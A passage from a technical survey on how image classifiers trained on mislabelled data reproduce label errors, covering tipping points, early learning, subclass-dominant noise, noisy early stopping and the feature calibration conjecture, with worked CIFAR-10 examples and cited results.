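The majority-follower classifies every cat as "cat", so its clean test accuracy is 100%. Its noisy test accuracy is 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.97, or 97%.

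The sampler labels 30% of cats "dog". Its clean test accuracy is 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.7 = 97%, and its noisy test accuracy is 0.9 + 0.1 × (0.7² + 0.3²) = 95.8%.

A third network gets 3% of every class wrong and divides these mistakes evenly among the nine wrong labels. Its clean test accuracy is also 97%. On cats, it agrees with the noisy label 0.97 × 0.7 + (0.03/9) × 0.3 = 68% of the time, so its noisy test accuracy is 0.9 × 0.97 + 0.1 × 0.68 = 94.1%.

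At $p = 60\%$, most cats are labeled "dog", and the majority-follower calls all of them dogs. Its clean accuracy drops to 0.9 + 0.1 × 0 = 90%, while its noisy accuracy is 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.6 = 96%. The sampler still calls 40% of cats "cat", so its clean accuracy is 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 94% and its noisy accuracy is 0.9 + 0.1 × (0.4² + 0.6²) = 95.2%. A network that misclassifies 6% of each class also has a clean accuracy of 94%, but its noisy accuracy is 0.9 × 0.94 + 0.1 × (0.94 × 0.4 + (0.06/9) × 0.6) = 88.4%.

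| Network | Cats called "dog", p = 30% | Clean accuracy | Noisy accuracy | Cats called "dog", p = 60% | Clean accuracy | Noisy accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always gives the true label | 0% | 100% | 97% | 0% | 100% | 94% |
| Majority-follower | 0% | 100% | 97% | 100% | 90% | 96% |
| Sampler | 30% | 97% | 95.8% | 60% | 94% | 95.2% |
| Errors spread evenly | 0.3% | 97% | 94.1% | 0.7% | 94% | 88.4% |

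With clean test labels, only the confusion matrix distinguishes the last two networks. Their noisy accuracies differ by 1.7 points at $p = 30\%$, but a real network's ordinary mistakes can easily lower its accuracy by more than that.

The networks' ranking by accuracy also depends on the noise rate and on whether the test labels are clean or noisy. On clean labels, the majority-follower is more accurate than the sampler at 30% noise and less accurate at 60%. On noisy labels, it is more accurate than the sampler at both rates, and at 60% it is also more accurate than the network that always predicts the true class.

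In *TrustNet*, Ghiassi, Younesian and colleagues (2020) derived a formula for the sampler's noisy accuracy when only some classes are noisy. When they corrupted five of the ten CIFAR-10 classes, the measured accuracies stayed within about three percentage points of the formula at every noise rate above zero. The same calculation gives the 95.8% in the table for nine clean classes and one pair flip at 30%.

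A precision of three points would be far too coarse for the cats. When the noise rate $p$ is below 50%, the majority-follower's lead over the sampler in noisy accuracy is $w\,p\,(1-2p)$, where $w$ is the share of the data in the noisy classes. With cats alone, the lead peaks at 1.25 points, at $p = 25\%$. With five noisy classes, it can reach 6.25 points. In both cases, it falls to zero as $p$ approaches 50%, where the two networks' confusion matrices differ most.

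### The tipping point

The majority-follower's step comes where a wrong label overtakes the true one, which Oyen and colleagues call the tipping point. Under uniform noise, each of the $K-1$ wrong labels has probability $p/(K-1)$. The true label stays ahead as long as $1-p$ is larger than this, which means

$$p < \frac{K-1}{K}$$

The limit is 90% for ten classes and 99.9% for the 1,000 classes of ImageNet. It also holds for unclear images that could belong to more than one class, because uniform noise changes the label probabilities in a simple way:

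$$P(\tilde{y}=k \mid x) = \left(1-\frac{Kp}{K-1}\right)P(y=k \mid x) + \frac{p}{K-1}$$

Below the tipping point, the bracket is positive, so the noise brings the probabilities closer together but keeps their order. At the tipping point, the bracket is zero and every label is equally likely. Above it, the bracket is negative and the order reverses.

If a class's errors are split equally among only $s$ wrong labels, the tipping point falls to $s/(s+1)$, which is 83% for five wrong labels, 67% for two and 50% for one. An unequal split lowers it further. When the most common wrong label receives a fraction $t$ of the errors, the tipping point is $1/(1+t)$, so two wrong labels that split the errors 60 to 40 have a tipping point of 62.5%.

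Errors concentrated in one kind of image can reduce accuracy at a much lower overall error rate, because each kind of image has its own majority label. Suppose 10% of all labels are wrong, and all the errors fall on a recognisable kind of image that makes up 19% of the data. More than half of those images then have wrong labels. If the wrong labels are all the same, a network that learns the majority label gets the whole 19% wrong. This fits the results of Oyen and colleagues, who found that accuracy dropped at low error rates when they mislabelled points far from the class boundaries, where enough errors together create a new boundary.

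The theory assumes a classifier that knows the exact label probabilities, as if it had unlimited data. The thresholds for class-correlated noise also assume that the classes don't overlap. Oyen and colleagues note that only experiments can show how far the results apply to real networks, and their own experiments give a mixed answer. They corrupted CIFAR-10 so that all the wrong labels of a class named one other class, and measured clean test accuracy:

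| Share of wrong labels | Sampler's prediction | Ordinary ResNet-32 | With CleanLab |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 80% | 78% | 88% |
| 40% | 60% | 59% | 83% |
| 60% | 40% | 35% | 22% |
| 80% | 20% | 15% | 5% |

The ordinary network shows no step at 50% and stays fairly close to the sampler's line. CleanLab, which removes examples whose labels look wrong and then does the final training run on the rest, produces a sharp drop between 40% and 60%. For this kind of noise, the tipping point describes a network trained on filtered data much better than it describes an ordinary network.

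Oyen and colleagues give a quadratic formula for the Bayes-optimal classifier's accuracy on noisy test labels, but using it for predictions can be misleading. Their proof replaces the choice of the most likely label with each label's probability, so the formula describes a classifier that samples labels according to those probabilities. With ten perfectly separable classes and 30% uniform noise, the formula gives 50%, while a classifier that always picks the most likely label would score 70%. Their formula for clean accuracy uses a smooth approximation to choosing the most likely label, so it gives a steep curve instead of the true step.

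### Relative signal strength

A tipping point is a single number for a whole class, which is too crude when the noise varies from image to image. In 2024, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, in *Label Noise*, proposed a measure for each input, the relative signal strength. It compares the lead of the top label under the noisy probabilities with the lead under the true ones:

$$M(x) = \min_j \frac{\max_i P(\tilde{y}=i \mid x) - P(\tilde{y}=j \mid x)}{\max_i P(y=i \mid x) - P(y=j \mid x)}$$

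where $0/0$ counts as infinity. For an unmistakable cat with $p$ below 50%, the smallest ratio comes from comparing "cat" with "dog". It is $((1-p)-p)/(1-0) = 1-2p$, or 0.4 at a noise rate of 30%. From 50% upwards it is zero, because "cat" no longer has a lead over "dog".

A blurred picture might have a 60% chance of being a cat and a 40% chance of being a dog. If 10% of cats become "dog", the noisy probabilities are 54% and 46%, and the strength is 0.08/0.2 = 0.4. Noise of 10% therefore lowers this picture's strength as much as noise of 30% lowers a clear cat's. At about 17% noise, the blurred picture's strength is zero.

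Zhu and colleagues use the measure to bound how far a classifier's clean error can exceed the lowest possible error. They analyse a learner that ignores the noise and picks, from a fixed family of classifiers, the one with the fewest errors on the noisy labels. Let $r$ be the share of inputs whose strength is at most $\kappa$, let $n$ be the number of training examples and let $D$ measure the capacity of the family. If the family includes the best classifier for the noisy labels, the expected excess error is at most about

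$$r + \frac{1}{\kappa}\sqrt{\frac{D}{n}}$$

apart from constants and logarithmic factors in the second term. More data reduces only that term. If every image had a strength of 0.4, the learner would need about six times as many examples as with clean labels to get the same bound, and at 0.1 it would need a hundred times as many. In the worst case, no other learning method can do much better from noisy labels alone. But the bound is of little use for a network with enough capacity to memorise its training set, since $D$ is then large compared with $n$.

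When the true classes don't overlap, the noise leaves the best answer unchanged everywhere if and only if the true label remains the most common label for every input. Flipping the labels of 30% of cats meets this condition. Zhu and colleagues also prove that only uniform noise is harmless for every possible set of true probabilities, although its rate may vary from input to input. *Robust Minimax Boosting with Performance Guarantees* (2025) studies a method that combines many simple classifiers. It reports that uniform symmetric noise below 50% does not affect the method's error if the training set is large enough, but that uneven noise weakens the guarantee.

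Because of this, the majority-follower's line need not be flat below 50%. If a picture could only be a cat or a dog, and 30% of cats are relabelled as dogs, "cat" remains the top label only when the picture has more than a 71% chance of being a cat. For pictures with a 50% to 71% chance, the top label changes from "cat" to "dog". A modest rise in cat-to-dog errors therefore does not prove that the network is a sampler. The experimenter can estimate the rise in advance by training a network on true labels and counting the test cats that fall in this range, provided the network's probabilities are reliable. Flipping cats to trucks largely avoids the problem, since few pictures could be either.

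A dataset can have many wrong labels but few inputs with no signal. Zhu and colleagues studied a set of human labels for CIFAR-10 in which about 40% were wrong. They trained one simple classifier on the true labels and another on the human labels, then used the outputs to estimate the two sets of probabilities. By this estimate, at most 4% of the images had no signal. The classifier trained on the human labels, which used image features from an existing network, reached 95.7% accuracy on clean test data, about what a majority-follower should achieve.

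### Predictions for networks that fit every label

A classifier can reproduce every wrong training label without repeating the errors on new inputs. Barzilai, Kornowski and Shamir (2025) demonstrate this in *Overfitting Regimes of Nadaraya-Watson Interpolators* with a simple rule that has one adjustable setting, $\beta$. The rule classifies a new point by a vote of all the training points, each weighted by $1/\text{distance}^{\beta}$. On a training point it returns the stored label, so it interpolates at every value of $\beta$.

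They analyse two classes in which every label flips independently with the same probability $p$, below 50%. What happens on new points depends on how $\beta$ compares with $d$, the number of dimensions of the data:

- If $\beta = d$, the clean error goes to zero as the training set grows, and the rule becomes a majority-follower.
- If $\beta > d$, a few nearby points decide the vote, and some clean error remains that depends on $p$. When $\beta$ is very large, the nearest point outweighs all the others and the rule becomes a sampler.
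- If $\beta < d$, distant points have too much influence. For some problems a fixed amount of clean error remains however small $p$ is.

Nikolaou (2026), in *What Interpolators Store and What They Express*, separates the two things that this example pulls apart. Storage is the information about the training labels that a trained model retains. Every interpolator must store the same amount of label noise, which for 5,000 cats at $p = 30\%$ is about 4,400 bits. Expression is the part of the training sample's information that reaches the answers on new inputs. It is measured by

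$$V(x) = H(f(x))$$

the entropy, or unpredictability, of the answer at $x$ when the model trains again on a fresh sample. If the answer is always the same, $V(x)$ is zero.

Nikolaou compared five learners on an artificial two-class task where 15% of the labels were wrong on average. All five fitted almost every training label. A perfect sampler would have had a noisy test error 10 points above the minimum. The random forest, which averages many decision trees, was 0.5 points above the minimum, close to a majority-follower. A single decision tree was 13.1 points above the minimum. The nearest-neighbour rule was 12.5 points above, somewhat worse than a sampler, because irrelevant features sometimes led it to a neighbour of the wrong kind. None of the five was a neural network, so the results show what is possible with interpolation but not what a ResNet will do.

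The experimenter can also predict $V(x)$ for several networks trained on separate samples, each with 30% of cats labelled "dog", and shown the same new cats. Majority-followers will agree on "cat" for every clear picture. Samplers will each call about 30% of the cats dogs. These may be different cats for each network, with $V(x)$ as high as 0.88 bits, which would suggest that the errors come from the accidents of each training sample. If they are the same cats, $V(x)$ will be zero, and the cause is more likely something in the pictures. Agreement does not show that the answers are right, since at $p = 60\%$ majority-followers would all call every clear cat a dog. Nikolaou warns that $V$ can fail under asymmetric noise.

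## Measuring after one epoch

After one pass through the training set, a network has been trained on each mislabelled cat image only once. If it already classifies new cat images as dogs at the noise rate, repeated exposure to particular wrong labels cannot be the reason. In most experiments, though, a network's top predictions early in training are largely correct, even for training images with wrong labels. Many data-cleaning methods depend on these early predictions, which are much more reliable when the label errors are scattered than when they share a recognisable feature.

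### Why early answers are mostly right

Before training, a network for CIFAR-10 gives each of the ten labels a probability of about 10%. Every training image then raises the output for its own label and lowers the other nine. Over $N$ images that look alike to the network, the total push on label $j$ is

$$N\,(s_j - q_j)$$

where $s_j$ is the share of those images with the label $j$ and $q_j$ is the network's current probability for it. At the start of training, the 5,000 cats push the outputs as follows:

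| Labels of the 5,000 cats | Push on "cat" | Push on "dog" | Push on each other label |
|---|---|---|---|
| All correct | +4,500 | −500 | −500 |
| 30% uniform noise | +3,000 | −333 | −333 |
| 30% labelled "dog" | +3,000 | +1,000 | −500 |

"Cat" gets the strongest push in every row, so the network soon answers "cat" for all cat images, including the mislabelled ones. With uniform noise, each wrong label is rare enough that its output still goes down. When all the wrong labels are "dog", the "dog" output is pushed up from the first updates, a third as strongly as "cat". The pushes stop only when the probabilities reach 70% for "cat" and 30% for "dog". After one epoch, a network can therefore have high clean test accuracy while its probabilities already show the error pattern. The calculation treats all cats as identical and leaves out images of other classes. Training on real dogs also raises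 the "dog" output for cats, so the probabilities need to be compared with those of a network trained on true labels for the same time.

Liu, Niles-Weed and colleagues (2020), in *Early-Learning Regularization Prevents Memorization of Noisy Labels*, prove that early learning occurs in a simple case, and they follow the training beyond it. Their data are two clouds of points in a space with many dimensions, one around $+v$ and the other around $-v$. Some of the points have a random label instead of their true one. A linear classifier trains on all $n$ points at every step, and its gradient for class $c$ is

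$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} x_i\,(q_{i,c}-\tilde{y}_{i,c})$$

Here $q_{i,c}$ is the classifier's probability that point $x_i$ belongs to class $c$, and $\tilde{y}_{i,c}$ is 1 if the training label is $c$ and 0 otherwise. The size of the bracketed term determines how much each point contributes.

At first the classifier gives each class about the same probability, so all the brackets are about equally large. Correctly labelled points pull it toward the direction $v$ that separates the clouds, and mislabelled points pull it the other way. With 20% wrong labels, the two pulls are 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.40 and 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.10. The pull from the correct labels is stronger, so accuracy rises on the mislabelled points too.

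Once the classifier has learned to give the true class a probability of 90%, the bracket is 0.1 for a correctly labelled point and 0.9 for a mislabelled one. The pull of the correct labels is now 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08 and that of the wrong labels is 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18, so the wrong labels dominate even though their number hasn't changed. The correct labels contribute much less than before because the classifier already fits them.

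If $v$ were the only direction available, the classifier would settle at 80%, where the pulls are equal. But each point also has its own random coordinates. When the space has nearly as many dimensions as training points, the classifier can use those coordinates to fit the wrong labels one by one, and Liu and colleagues prove that it eventually fits them all. In a neural network, the same bracketed term multiplies the derivatives of the network's outputs, so they expect training to follow a similar course.

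The early phase in this proof lasts on the order of $1/\eta$ steps, where $\eta$ is the step size. Each step uses the whole training set and so counts as a full epoch, whereas training in small batches takes hundreds of steps per epoch. The proof therefore gives no reason to expect early learning to be complete exactly when the first epoch ends.

*On the Role of Label Noise in the Feature Learning Process* (2025) extends the analysis to a two-layer convolutional network and to class-correlated noise. Each input has one patch that depends on the class and another with random details. The two classes can have different flip rates, provided both are above zero and below one half. At the end of the first stage, the network predicts the true class of every training example, including the mislabelled ones. In the second stage it uses the random patches to fit some of the wrong labels, and its test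 error is then at least half the smaller flip rate. But the test inputs reuse random patches from the training set, which makes memorised details more harmful than they would be on new inputs. The result also doesn't strictly cover the cats and dogs case, where no dogs are labelled "cat", so one flip rate is zero.

Liu and colleagues trained a ResNet-34 on real images from CIFAR-10 after flipping 40% of the labels at random. They tracked the correctly and wrongly labelled images separately. At first the network predicted the true class for many of the mislabelled images, but later it predicted the wrong labels they had been given.

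They then tried to preserve the early answers by keeping a running average of the network's past outputs for each image and adding a loss term that rewards agreement with it. Clean test accuracy was 89.2% with 40% uniform noise, compared with 81.9% for ordinary training, and 90.1% with 40% asymmetric noise, compared with 80.1%. If the asymmetric noise followed the usual five CIFAR-10 flips, a sampler could not have scored above 80%, so the top answers the method preserved were mostly the true ones. This is fairly good evidence that early learning also occurs with class-correlated noise, at least while the true label is the most common one in its class.

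The idea that networks learn simple patterns before they memorise comes from Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2017), in *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks*. In one experiment, they trained a small network for a single epoch, repeated this 100 times with new starting weights and a new order of examples, and counted how often it misclassified each of 1,000 examples. On real data, the network classified many examples correctly nearly every time and misclassified others nearly every time. When they replaced the images with random static, error rates varied between examples about as much as chance would produce. With real images and random labels, error rates varied less than on real data but more than chance would produce, which Arpit and colleagues take as a sign that the network still used some shared patterns.

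They also searched near new inputs for points that the same network would classify differently. Such points were much more common after training on random data, which suggests that fitting random data requires a more complicated division of the input space. But wrong labels can also form a simple pattern if many of them share a feature.

### Errors that the network learns first

In *Subclass-Dominant Label Noise*, Bai, Han and colleagues (2023) built a data set with this property. They divided the airplanes in CIFAR-10 into flying and landed ones and relabelled every landed one as "automobile". This made 2.7% of all labels wrong, slightly less than the 3% in the cats-and-dogs example. In both data sets, about 30% of one class is labelled as another. But unlike the mislabelled cats, which look like the other cats, the mislabelled airplanes can be distinguished from the other airplanes.

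They trained a ResNet-18 for 100 epochs. After each epoch they selected the training images whose label matched the network's prediction, a common way to find labels that are probably correct, and counted how many mislabelled images were among them. Stopping early excluded most of the wrong labels when the noise was uniform, but not when landed airplanes were mislabelled, because the network learned early in training to classify them as automobiles.

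The formula for the push explains why. All landed airplanes are labelled "automobile", so they push toward that label as consistently as real cars do. They also share visible features, such as the ground beneath them. The correctly labelled flying airplanes push the other way somewhat, because they also have wings and a fuselage, but the network can separate the two groups by their surroundings. Many ordinary classes contain several kinds of object that look quite different, and from the labels alone, landed airplanes are another kind of automobile. There is therefore no reason to expect the network to learn them later than any other kind.

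This experiment measured agreement on training images, so it doesn't by itself show how the network would classify new images of landed airplanes. Bai and colleagues got better evidence from a second data set, CIFAR-100. They trained only on its 20 superclasses and relabelled images from one of the five subgroups in each. For example, they changed the label on whale images from "aquatic mammals" to "fish". Relabelling every image in these subgroups makes 20% of all labels wrong.

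A network's best clean test accuracy at any point in training was 85.2% with the true labels and 68.5% with the subgroups relabelled. If the network had given the wrong superclass to every new image from those subgroups and done as well as before on the rest, it would have scored 0.8 × 85.2% = 68.2%. The error had therefore almost certainly carried over to new images, and stopping training earlier or later would not have avoided it. At the same overall noise rate, the best accuracy was 72.3% with uniform noise and 73.4% with pair flips. Retraining the last layer on true labels recovered much of the lost accuracy.

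Bai and colleagues also varied the share of each subgroup they relabelled, from 0% to 100%. Stopping early worked well at low rates in all the superclasses, but the number of wrong labels the network reproduced rose rapidly above 50%. This is the tipping point expected for a network that can recognise the subgroup, because the wrong label becomes the subgroup's most common label there. The effect varied a good deal between classes, and wrong labels were easier to filter out in classes whose members look alike, such as trees and flowers, than in varied ones such as insects.

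At 60%, a network that gave every new image from the affected subgroups its subgroup's majority label would score about 68%, and a sampler would score about 75%. The best measured accuracy, 74.3%, is close to the sampler's score, but a network could also reach it by following the wrong majority in the subgroups it recognises and ignoring it in the others. A confusion matrix with a separate row for each subgroup would help distinguish these two behaviours.

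Pretraining on unlabelled images did not solve the problem. Bai and colleagues took two networks pretrained this way and trained them on data where 90% of each affected subgroup was mislabelled. Both learned the correct labels faster than a network trained from scratch, but they also fitted the wrong labels faster. The gap between how well they fitted correct and wrong labels became much smaller after a few epochs, and the better pretrained network fitted the wrong labels sooner than the other. An experimenter who starts from a pretrained network should expect a shorter period of mostly correct answers.

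### Three meanings of "one epoch"

Results "after one epoch" can come from three kinds of training run, and the differences matter for this test.

The first is the opening epoch of a long run. Bai and colleagues trained on the CIFAR-100 subgroups for 300 epochs, with a step size that started at 0.02 and followed a cosine curve down. After one epoch, the step size is still more than 99.99% of its starting value. The network is therefore changing quickly when the experimenter measures it, and the last few batches can affect its answers. A batch of 128 CIFAR-10 images contains about 13 cats, of which about four would be labeled "dog" in the running example, but some batches will have one mislabeled cat and others eight. A measurement at this point can show the order in which a network learns things, but it is weak evidence of what the network would settle on after seeing each image once. Repeating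 the run with different orders of images, or averaging several measurements around the end of the epoch, reduces the influence of the last batches.

The second kind of run lasts only one epoch, and the step size falls to nearly zero by the end. This gives the network time to settle, so the run is a better test of what a network can learn from seeing each label once. On CIFAR-10, however, the run is only 391 updates long, so a network that fails to repeat a subgroup error may not have learned to recognise the subgroup yet. An experimenter can check this by training a second network in the same way, with the subgroup names as labels.

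The third kind is a single pass over a very large data set, which allows many updates without repeating any example. Bai and colleagues trained a ResNet-50, pretrained on ImageNet, for one epoch on Clothing1M, a set of a million clothing pictures with many wrong labels. With batches of 64, 950,000 pictures give almost 15,000 updates. They then examined pictures that had both an original label and a checked one. Among the leather jackets, 313 had a wrong label that matched the network's prediction, and only 23 had the correct label. The network's predictions didn't match those 23 labels, so a filter that kept only matching labels would have thrown out the correct ones and kept the wrong ones.

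A single pass over a large data set gives the strongest evidence of the three designs that a network can learn an error pattern without repetition. Near-duplicates can weaken this evidence, because a network may see the same photograph many times in one epoch if a shop uses it in several listings. The experimenter should therefore remove close copies before training.

Theory also suggests that a single pass leaves the error pattern in place. In *A Theoretical Analysis of Learning with Noisily Labeled Data*, Xu, Qian and colleagues (2021) point out that each example in the first epoch is new and statistically independent of the network's current parameters. The average update therefore reduces the expected loss over all possible data, not just the training loss. This no longer holds in later epochs, because the parameters already depend on the repeated examples.

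Xu and colleagues analyse two classes, labelled −1 and +1, with a squared loss. A share $\gamma$ of the examples have labels decided by a coin toss. On average, these labels pull the output toward zero, much as a regulariser does, and zero favours neither class. They conclude that the loss on clean labels after one epoch shrinks toward zero as the training set grows. This cannot be right as stated, because the output with the lowest expected loss is $(1-\gamma)$ times the true label, and its clean loss is $\gamma^2/2$ however much data there is. That output still has the correct sign for any $\gamma$ below 1, though, so the part of the argument that matters for accuracy still holds.

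The same reasoning gives a different result for class-correlated noise, because the outputs with the lowest expected loss include the error rates. A single pass over enough data brings the network closer to those outputs. Training for one epoch rules out repeated exposure to an example as an explanation, but it does not prevent the network from learning the error pattern.

Drawing new wrong labels at every step can also separate the effect of repetition from that of training length. Huang, Han and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Label Noise Gradient Descent Improve Generalization*, studied this as a way to improve training. For a two-layer network whose inputs contain a weak class signal and strong random details, they prove that ordinary training on correct labels ends with a test error of at least 24%. Flipping a small, newly chosen share of the labels at each step keeps the network from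 fitting the random details so closely, and the test error becomes very small.

An experimenter could apply the same idea to the cats by choosing a different 30% to label "dog" in every epoch. The error pattern would stay the same throughout training, but no cat would have a fixed wrong label to memorise. If the network's top answers on new cats follow the sampler's diagonal when the wrong labels are fixed, but stay at "cat" when they are redrawn, then fitting the fixed labels is the likely cause of the sampling.

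### Cues that a network learns in a single pass

Research on spurious features is relevant to the last design in the series, the planted cue. A spurious feature predicts the label in the training data but does not determine the true class, such as the land background in a photo of a landbird. Most of this research uses correct labels, so it shows how quickly a network learns a cue but not how it responds to wrong labels.

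In *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026) analyse a two-layer network that never sees an example twice. Each input is a list of $d$ numbers, each −1 or +1. The true class depends on whether the first two numbers are equal, so neither one alone predicts it. The third number is the cue, which agrees with the true class in all but a share $\lambda$ of cases. They prove that the network learns the cue first and exponentially fast. By the end of training, its accuracy approaches 100% where the cue agrees with the class and 0% where it disagrees. In the best-known earlier analysis, the same amount of training is enough to learn the true rule when there is no cue.

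The mechanism closely resembles the one in Liu and colleagues' proof. Once the cue fits the great majority of examples, those examples contribute very little to the gradient, so almost nothing pushes the network toward the true rule. Here, though, the network learns the wrong rule in the early phase. The proof requires the exceptions to become rarer as $d$ grows. LaBonte and Muthukumar have preliminary evidence that when the exceptions remain a fixed share of the data, the network eventually learns the true rule as well, without forgetting the cue.

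*Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) reports the same order for pictures of landbirds on land. Early in training, the background's contribution to the output converged much faster than the bird's. The paper also proves this order for a simplified model of training, if the background is a strong enough feature and agrees with the label often enough.

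But the order is not universal. In *Complexity Matters*, Qiu, Kuang and Goel (2024) trained two-layer networks on fresh artificial examples and varied the complexity of the cue and the true rule. When both had a layered structure, in which learning a simple part helps with the next part, the network learned them at the same time. It learned the true rule more slowly when the cue was simpler or more strongly correlated with the class. Even when the cue agreed with the class 99% of the time, the network eventually learned the true rule perfectly, though it still kept the cue in its internal features.

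If an experimenter plants a cue and measures only once, after one epoch, the network could therefore be at almost any stage of learning. It may have learned only the cue, or part of both the cue and the true rule. Testing at several points within the epoch, on images where the cue and the true class disagree, would show which. Even if the cue has a strong effect early on, that effect may not last, since more training may teach the network the true rule.

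### Published numbers and the choice of a stopping point

Few papers give clean and noisy test accuracy after one epoch, for either uniform or class-correlated noise. Liu and colleagues and Bai and colleagues plot the course of training, but their tables report later or better epochs. The closest evidence on how the two kinds of noise compare early in training is indirect. *Which Strategies Matter for Noisy Label Classification?* (2020) grouped training examples by their loss and by the network's uncertainty, with 40% of the labels wrong. Under asymmetric noise, neither measure separated correct labels from wrong ones well, and both kinds of label were spread fairly evenly over the groups. Both measures worked better under uniform noise. From the tenth epoch on, the proportions of correct and wrong labels in the groups hardly changed under either kind of noise.

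For uniform noise, the missing noisy accuracies can be worked out from the clean ones. Toner and Storkey (2024), in *Noisy Early Stopping for Noisy Labels*, show that with $K$ classes and a noise rate $\eta$,

$$\text{noisy error} = \text{clean error} \times \left(1 - \frac{K\eta}{K-1}\right) + \eta$$

At 36% uniform noise and ten classes, the noisy accuracy is 4% plus 0.6 times the clean accuracy. A network with a clean accuracy of 90% after one epoch would have a noisy accuracy of 58%. Toner and Storkey trained a network on MNIST with this much noise, and its accuracies stayed very close to this formula from the first epochs to around the hundredth. Once one accuracy is known, the other therefore adds no information about what the network has learned. Class-correlated noise has no such formula, so both accuracies are worth reporting, along with the confusion matrix.

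Toner and Storkey mainly study when to stop training if the only labels available are noisy. Their method measures accuracy on held-out noisy labels after every epoch, stops when it has not improved for ten epochs, and keeps the best network so far. This should work well under uniform noise because, according to the formula, the network with the lowest noisy error also has the lowest clean error, as long as the true label remains the most common. They prove that only uniform noise guarantees this for every possible set of classifiers.

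Choosing a model by its accuracy on noisy labels can go wrong. With 42% pair noise, the decision tree depth that did best on noisy labels had a clean accuracy 18% below that of the best depth. But when a neural network was trained on the same data, its clean and noisy accuracies peaked at almost the same epoch. Across ten noisy data sets and six loss functions, stopping training based on noisy labels did about as well as using clean ones in 93% of the settings. On MNIST with uniform noise and the usual loss, stopping on noisy labels gave a clean accuracy of 88.4%, compared with 34.2% for a network that trained to the end. Toner and Storkey say that their theory does not explain why this method works so well for networks.

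The method stops working once the wrong label becomes more common than the true one. In their experiments, this happened at a noise rate of 33% for asymmetric noise on MNIST and 90% for uniform noise on Fashion-MNIST. Just above these rates, stopping on noisy labels was already worse than stopping on clean ones. Among the landed airplanes, the wrong label is more common than the true one, even though only 2.7% of all labels are wrong. A network would therefore score better on held-out labels with the same errors by calling these airplanes automobiles.

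Noisy validation labels are therefore a poor way to choose when to test for learned errors. With 30% of cats labelled "dog", a majority-follower scores higher on noisy labels than a sampler. If a network changes from one into the other during training, the stopping rule will tend to pick an epoch in which its top answers do not show the error pattern. That may be what a product developer wants, but an experimenter should decide in advance which epochs to measure and report the results for all of them.

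Clean accuracy can also peak late in training. Boncoraglio and Zdeborová (2026), in *When is early stopping beneficial under label noise?*, trained networks to tell cats from dogs on 7,000 CIFAR-10 images, of which 1,400 were automobiles randomly labelled "cat" or "dog". Smaller and shallower networks became worse at classifying new cats and dogs as they fitted the automobiles. Larger, deeper networks had their best test results after they had fitted every random label, and training them for up to 1,500 epochs did little harm. The results were similar when the random labels were on cats and dogs instead of automobiles.

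Boncoraglio and Zdeborová also prove that a simpler model, whose features stay fixed during training, can reach its lowest test error at interpolation. This requires a particular balance between the part of the model that learns the shared rule and the part that can fit individual labels. They leave open how large networks reach a similar state. Their random labels favour neither class, so the experiments don't show whether class-correlated noise is equally harmless to large networks. Steady clean accuracy after the first epoch doesn't show that a network is still ignoring its wrong labels, because the networks in these experiments had fitted all of theirs.

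## Measuring after many epochs

In the running example, a network trained until it fits every label classifies 1,500 of the 5,000 training cats as dogs. If it stored those images as isolated exceptions, it would still recognise new cats. In the best-known experiments on ordinary image classifiers, however, networks misclassify about the same share of new images as of training images.

### Errors confined to a class that no label named

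In the animal-and-object experiment, Nakkiran and Bansal trained a WideResNet-28-10, a large image classifier that gets about 4% of test images wrong when trained on the ten true classes of CIFAR-10. After 200 epochs, the network fit the labels of all 50,000 training images, including the 30% of cats labelled "object". On the test set, it classified roughly 30% of cats as objects, while other animals were largely unaffected. A network that followed the majority label would have classified every cat as an animal, because 70% of the training cats have that label. Nakkiran and Bansal report much the same result for essentially any good image architecture trained until it fits every training label.

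In a variant, they numbered the classes from 0 to 9 and gave each image of class $k$ the label 1 with probability $k/10$ and the label 0 otherwise. So 30% of cats (class 3) had the label 1, compared with 90% of trucks (class 9). A majority-follower would answer 0 for every class up to deer (class 4) and 1 for every class from frogs (class 6) onward. In each class, the proportion of test images that the WideResNet labeled 1 was close to the proportion in the training data.

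They also returned to the ten ordinary labels and relabelled airplanes as automobiles, at rates from 0 to 100%. In this experiment, the network's errors rose in proportion to the relabelling rate, as a sampler's would, rather than jumping at 50% like a majority-follower's.

The most demanding version used a random confusion matrix. Each class kept its true label for 50% of its images, while 20% received one randomly chosen wrong label and 30% received another. The true label was still the most common one in every class, so a network that always predicted the most common label would get about 96% of clean test labels right. A network that predicted labels at their training frequencies would get about 50%. The confusion matrix on test images was close to the one for the training labels, with the same cells nearly empty. The network had therefore reproduced the direction and rate of the errors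 for all ten classes. Because the wrong labels were chosen at random, this pattern is very unlikely to come from real resemblances between the classes.

Most of these results come from one trained network per setting, so they give little information about how much the rates vary between runs. But the effect also appears outside neural networks. Nakkiran and Bansal grew decision trees until every leaf held a single example, and the trees reproduced the noise on several small tasks, such as classifying junctions in DNA from the 60 surrounding bases. A kernel method, which classifies an image by its similarity to the training images, did the same on MNIST.

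These other learners help to rule out the usual loss as the direct source of the error rate. That loss is lowest on average when a network gives each cat probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, but decision trees do not use it. Nakkiran and Bansal also scored only the top label, which would be "cat" for every cat with those probabilities.

### Feature calibration

Feature calibration, Nakkiran and Bansal's conjecture about interpolating networks, covers only groups that the network can recognise. To make this precise, they define a distinguishable feature as a rule $L$ that divides the inputs into groups, such that a network of the same kind, trained on $n$ examples labelled with their groups, puts new inputs in the right group with high probability:

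$$P\big(f_L(x) = L(x)\big) \ge 1 - \varepsilon$$

Here $f_L$ is the network trained on the group names, and the probability is also over the random choice of training set. The definition depends on the type of network, the training procedure, the inputs and the number of examples, but not on the labels of the actual task. The ten CIFAR-10 classes are a distinguishable feature for a WideResNet, with $\varepsilon$ of about 4%. A dog's breed or age might not be one without many more images.

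The feature calibration conjecture is about a network $f$ that trains on the noisy labels $\tilde{y}$ until it interpolates. For every distinguishable feature $L$, on new inputs,

$$\big(L(x), f(x)\big) \approx_\varepsilon \big(L(x), \tilde{y}\big)$$

In words, the network is a sampler within every group that it can recognise, and the experimenter never has to tell it which groups matter. The symbol $\approx_\varepsilon$ means that the two distributions have a total variation distance of at most $\varepsilon$:

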